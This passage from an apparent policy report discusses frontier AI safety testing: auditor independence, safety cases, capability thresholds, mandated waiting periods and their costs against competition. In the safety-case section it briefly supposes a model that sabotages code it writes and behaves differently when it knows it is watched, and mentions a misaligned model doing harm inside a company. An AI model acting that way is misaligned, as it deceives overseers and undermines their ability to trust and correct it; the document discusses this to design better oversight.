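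The terms on publication are somewhat better. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Readers will then know that evidence is missing, which they usually can't tell when a company publishes only a pass rate.

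Khan notes that a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and mentions rotation and independent selection as the standard remedies. The European Code, as written, goes further by requiring that outside evaluators have no financial dependence on the developer. Khan also questions whether the United States needs private auditors at all, since there are only about five leading developers and government staff could assess them, perhaps sooner and with more independence. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the American AI Security Act, similarly argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

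### Testing before and between launches

A launch date puts less pressure on tests that are not part of a launch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how many companies' safety policies already schedule some tests during training and after release. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing much of the work on risk before the final training run, to reduce the burden later. Before the new model exists, a team could choose its methods, write its prompts and measure its judge's reliability, leaving the weeks before launch for the trials.

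Periodic assessments take place at set intervals rather than before each launch. Under the European Code, a company must normally update its report on its most capable models every six months. OpenAI's June proposal includes periodic assessments by certified outsiders of matters such as security and the use of powerful models inside the company. If such an assessment takes two weeks longer than planned, it doesn't delay a product, so no one loses a bonus tied to a launch date.

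The drawback of periodic assessment is that its results may concern an old model. If a company releases a model every two months and assessors report every six, three models come out between reports, and each report may describe only one in detail. Periodic assessment therefore suits things that change slowly, such as security, monitoring and how managers treat warnings, but it cannot replace testing the model about to be released.

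OpenAI now wants its models to have safety cases, which are structured arguments that tie progress to evidence rather than to a date. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. This would put the first gate much earlier than release, which fits Marius Hobbhahn's argument that a misaligned model can do harm inside the company long before a launch.

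Suppose a team wants to argue that a model sabotages the code it writes in fewer than one in a thousand tasks. The team needs about 3,000 independent tasks without sabotage, evidence that the judge would have recognised sabotage, and a reason to think the model behaves the same when it knows it is being watched. If the team stops after 100 tasks, it can claim only that the rate is below 2.95 percent. A reviewer can see that this is weaker than the original claim, which would not be clear if the team reported only "no sabotage found".

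Requiring a team to argue that it is safe to continue works only if the reviewer is willing to reject the argument. The team wants to continue, and can usually find some reason why a missing test does not matter. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The outside assessors who began work in November may help, since OpenAI intends their first assessments to complement its safety cases.

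The stages after training need separate safety arguments because the dangers differ. IT之家 explains that once OpenAI's staff can use a model, they may give it access to the wider internet, company messages and code. A safety argument that relied on the model being isolated during training would no longer apply. The company then depends more on the model's alignment and on monitoring, so it has to test both before staff get access.

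Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, whatever the launch schedule. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. If perplexity were the only measure, a company could improve its models' reasoning, stay below the threshold and avoid having to demonstrate safeguards. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, which should make this harder. It has left open who would enforce the limits.

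### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the state of the art and using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait does not apply to public release. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human involvement, and to give people time to study each model before it helps create the next.

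Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the period, and that Anthropic's own voluntary rule exempts safety research. The possible extension matters because a wait with a fixed end date has the same weakness as a review deadline. From day 15, the voluntary rule no longer prevents a model from joining the research, even if the study of that model is unfinished.

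The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a two-week wait almost worthless. Häggström imagines that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months. Amodei describes the two-week wait as an experiment and a small first step, and Anthropic may lengthen it.

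A minimum time can also fail because days can pass with little testing. The quick team from the opening example could run its 100 trials in two days and do nothing for the next 12. A team with enough machines to run 3,000 trials in two days would have to wait just as long, even if it had already learned what it needed.

Still, a compulsory wait lowers the cost of testing while it lasts. In the earlier model of a release team, each day of testing cost 1. Suppose that 0.8 of this comes from the later launch and 0.2 from wages and computing. If no model may launch within 14 days of the end of training, the team loses the 0.8 on each of those days whether it tests or not, so a day of testing adds only 0.2. The table uses the same formula as before and rounds to whole days.

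| Share of the loss the team bears | Days of testing without the rule | Days of testing with a 14-day wait | Expected loss that remains, without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23 | 10 and 10 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 14 | 50 and 25 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9 | 100 and 40 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 100 and 100 |

A required minimum testing period makes no difference to a careful team, which already tests for longer. It helps most with teams that care somewhat about faults but would have launched too soon. A team that bears almost none of the loss from faults does no testing during the period, so a regulator would also have to require specific work from it, such as a minimum number of trials, a token budget and some hours of expert review.

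Anthropic's recent experience suggests that companies use extra time when they have it. While delaying its next model's training, Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, The Straits Times reports. That count does not show how serious the issues were. Anthropic also chose the delay itself, and a company that waits only because the law requires it may use the time less well.

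The length of a testing period is easier for outsiders to check than other measures of test effort. A regulator can compare the date training ended with the launch date, but needs records and expertise to judge whether 3,000 prompts were independent. Some faults also appear only over long periods of use, so finding them takes time. It therefore makes sense to require both a minimum time and a minimum amount of work, and to let a company shorten the time if it can show that the shorter test supports the same claim.

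### The case for speed

Every week of testing also delays any benefits the model would bring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a model could bring such a cure forward, a month's delay in releasing it would lead to more deaths. For most releases, the loss is smaller, because people can keep using the previous model and miss only a month of the new one's improvements.

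The effect of a testing rule also depends on whether delays accumulate. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and a new rule adds four weeks of testing to each. Every launch comes four weeks later than it would have, but the company still releases six models a year if work on the next one continues during testing. Delays do accumulate under a ban on using new models for research, because each generation can start to improve the next only after the wait. The ban is meant to have this effect, but it makes a 60-day wait before research use a much greater sacrifice than a 60-day wait before launch.

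Foreign competition is the other main objection. Amodei estimates that leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers did not wait, two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead, though the loss could be smaller because research could continue during the waits with the help of older models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

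The same argument favors a common rule over voluntary restraint. OpenAI complains that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage when it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. If every American company had to test for four weeks, none would fall behind another by testing. The race models predict that such a rule would remove much of the pressure to cut testing, though each company would still bear only part of the harm from its faults.

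Common rules create other risks. Freedom Bunker quotes a critic of Amodei's plan, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam argues that rules aimed only at the leading developers, which can afford many lawyers, would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Le Pogam also objects that the plan gives officials the power to stop a company but doesn't specify who would restrain them.

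Rules that cover only the most capable models would exempt most small firms, but a firm that tried to catch up with the leaders would have to comply. The Senate negotiators were considering a right to challenge a refusal in court, which would limit the officials' power.

Domestic rules do not bind developers in other countries, so Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, which are meant to preserve the American lead. A longer lead would make a given waiting period less harmful to the American position, and an agreement that covered testing would reduce the advantage of skipping tests.
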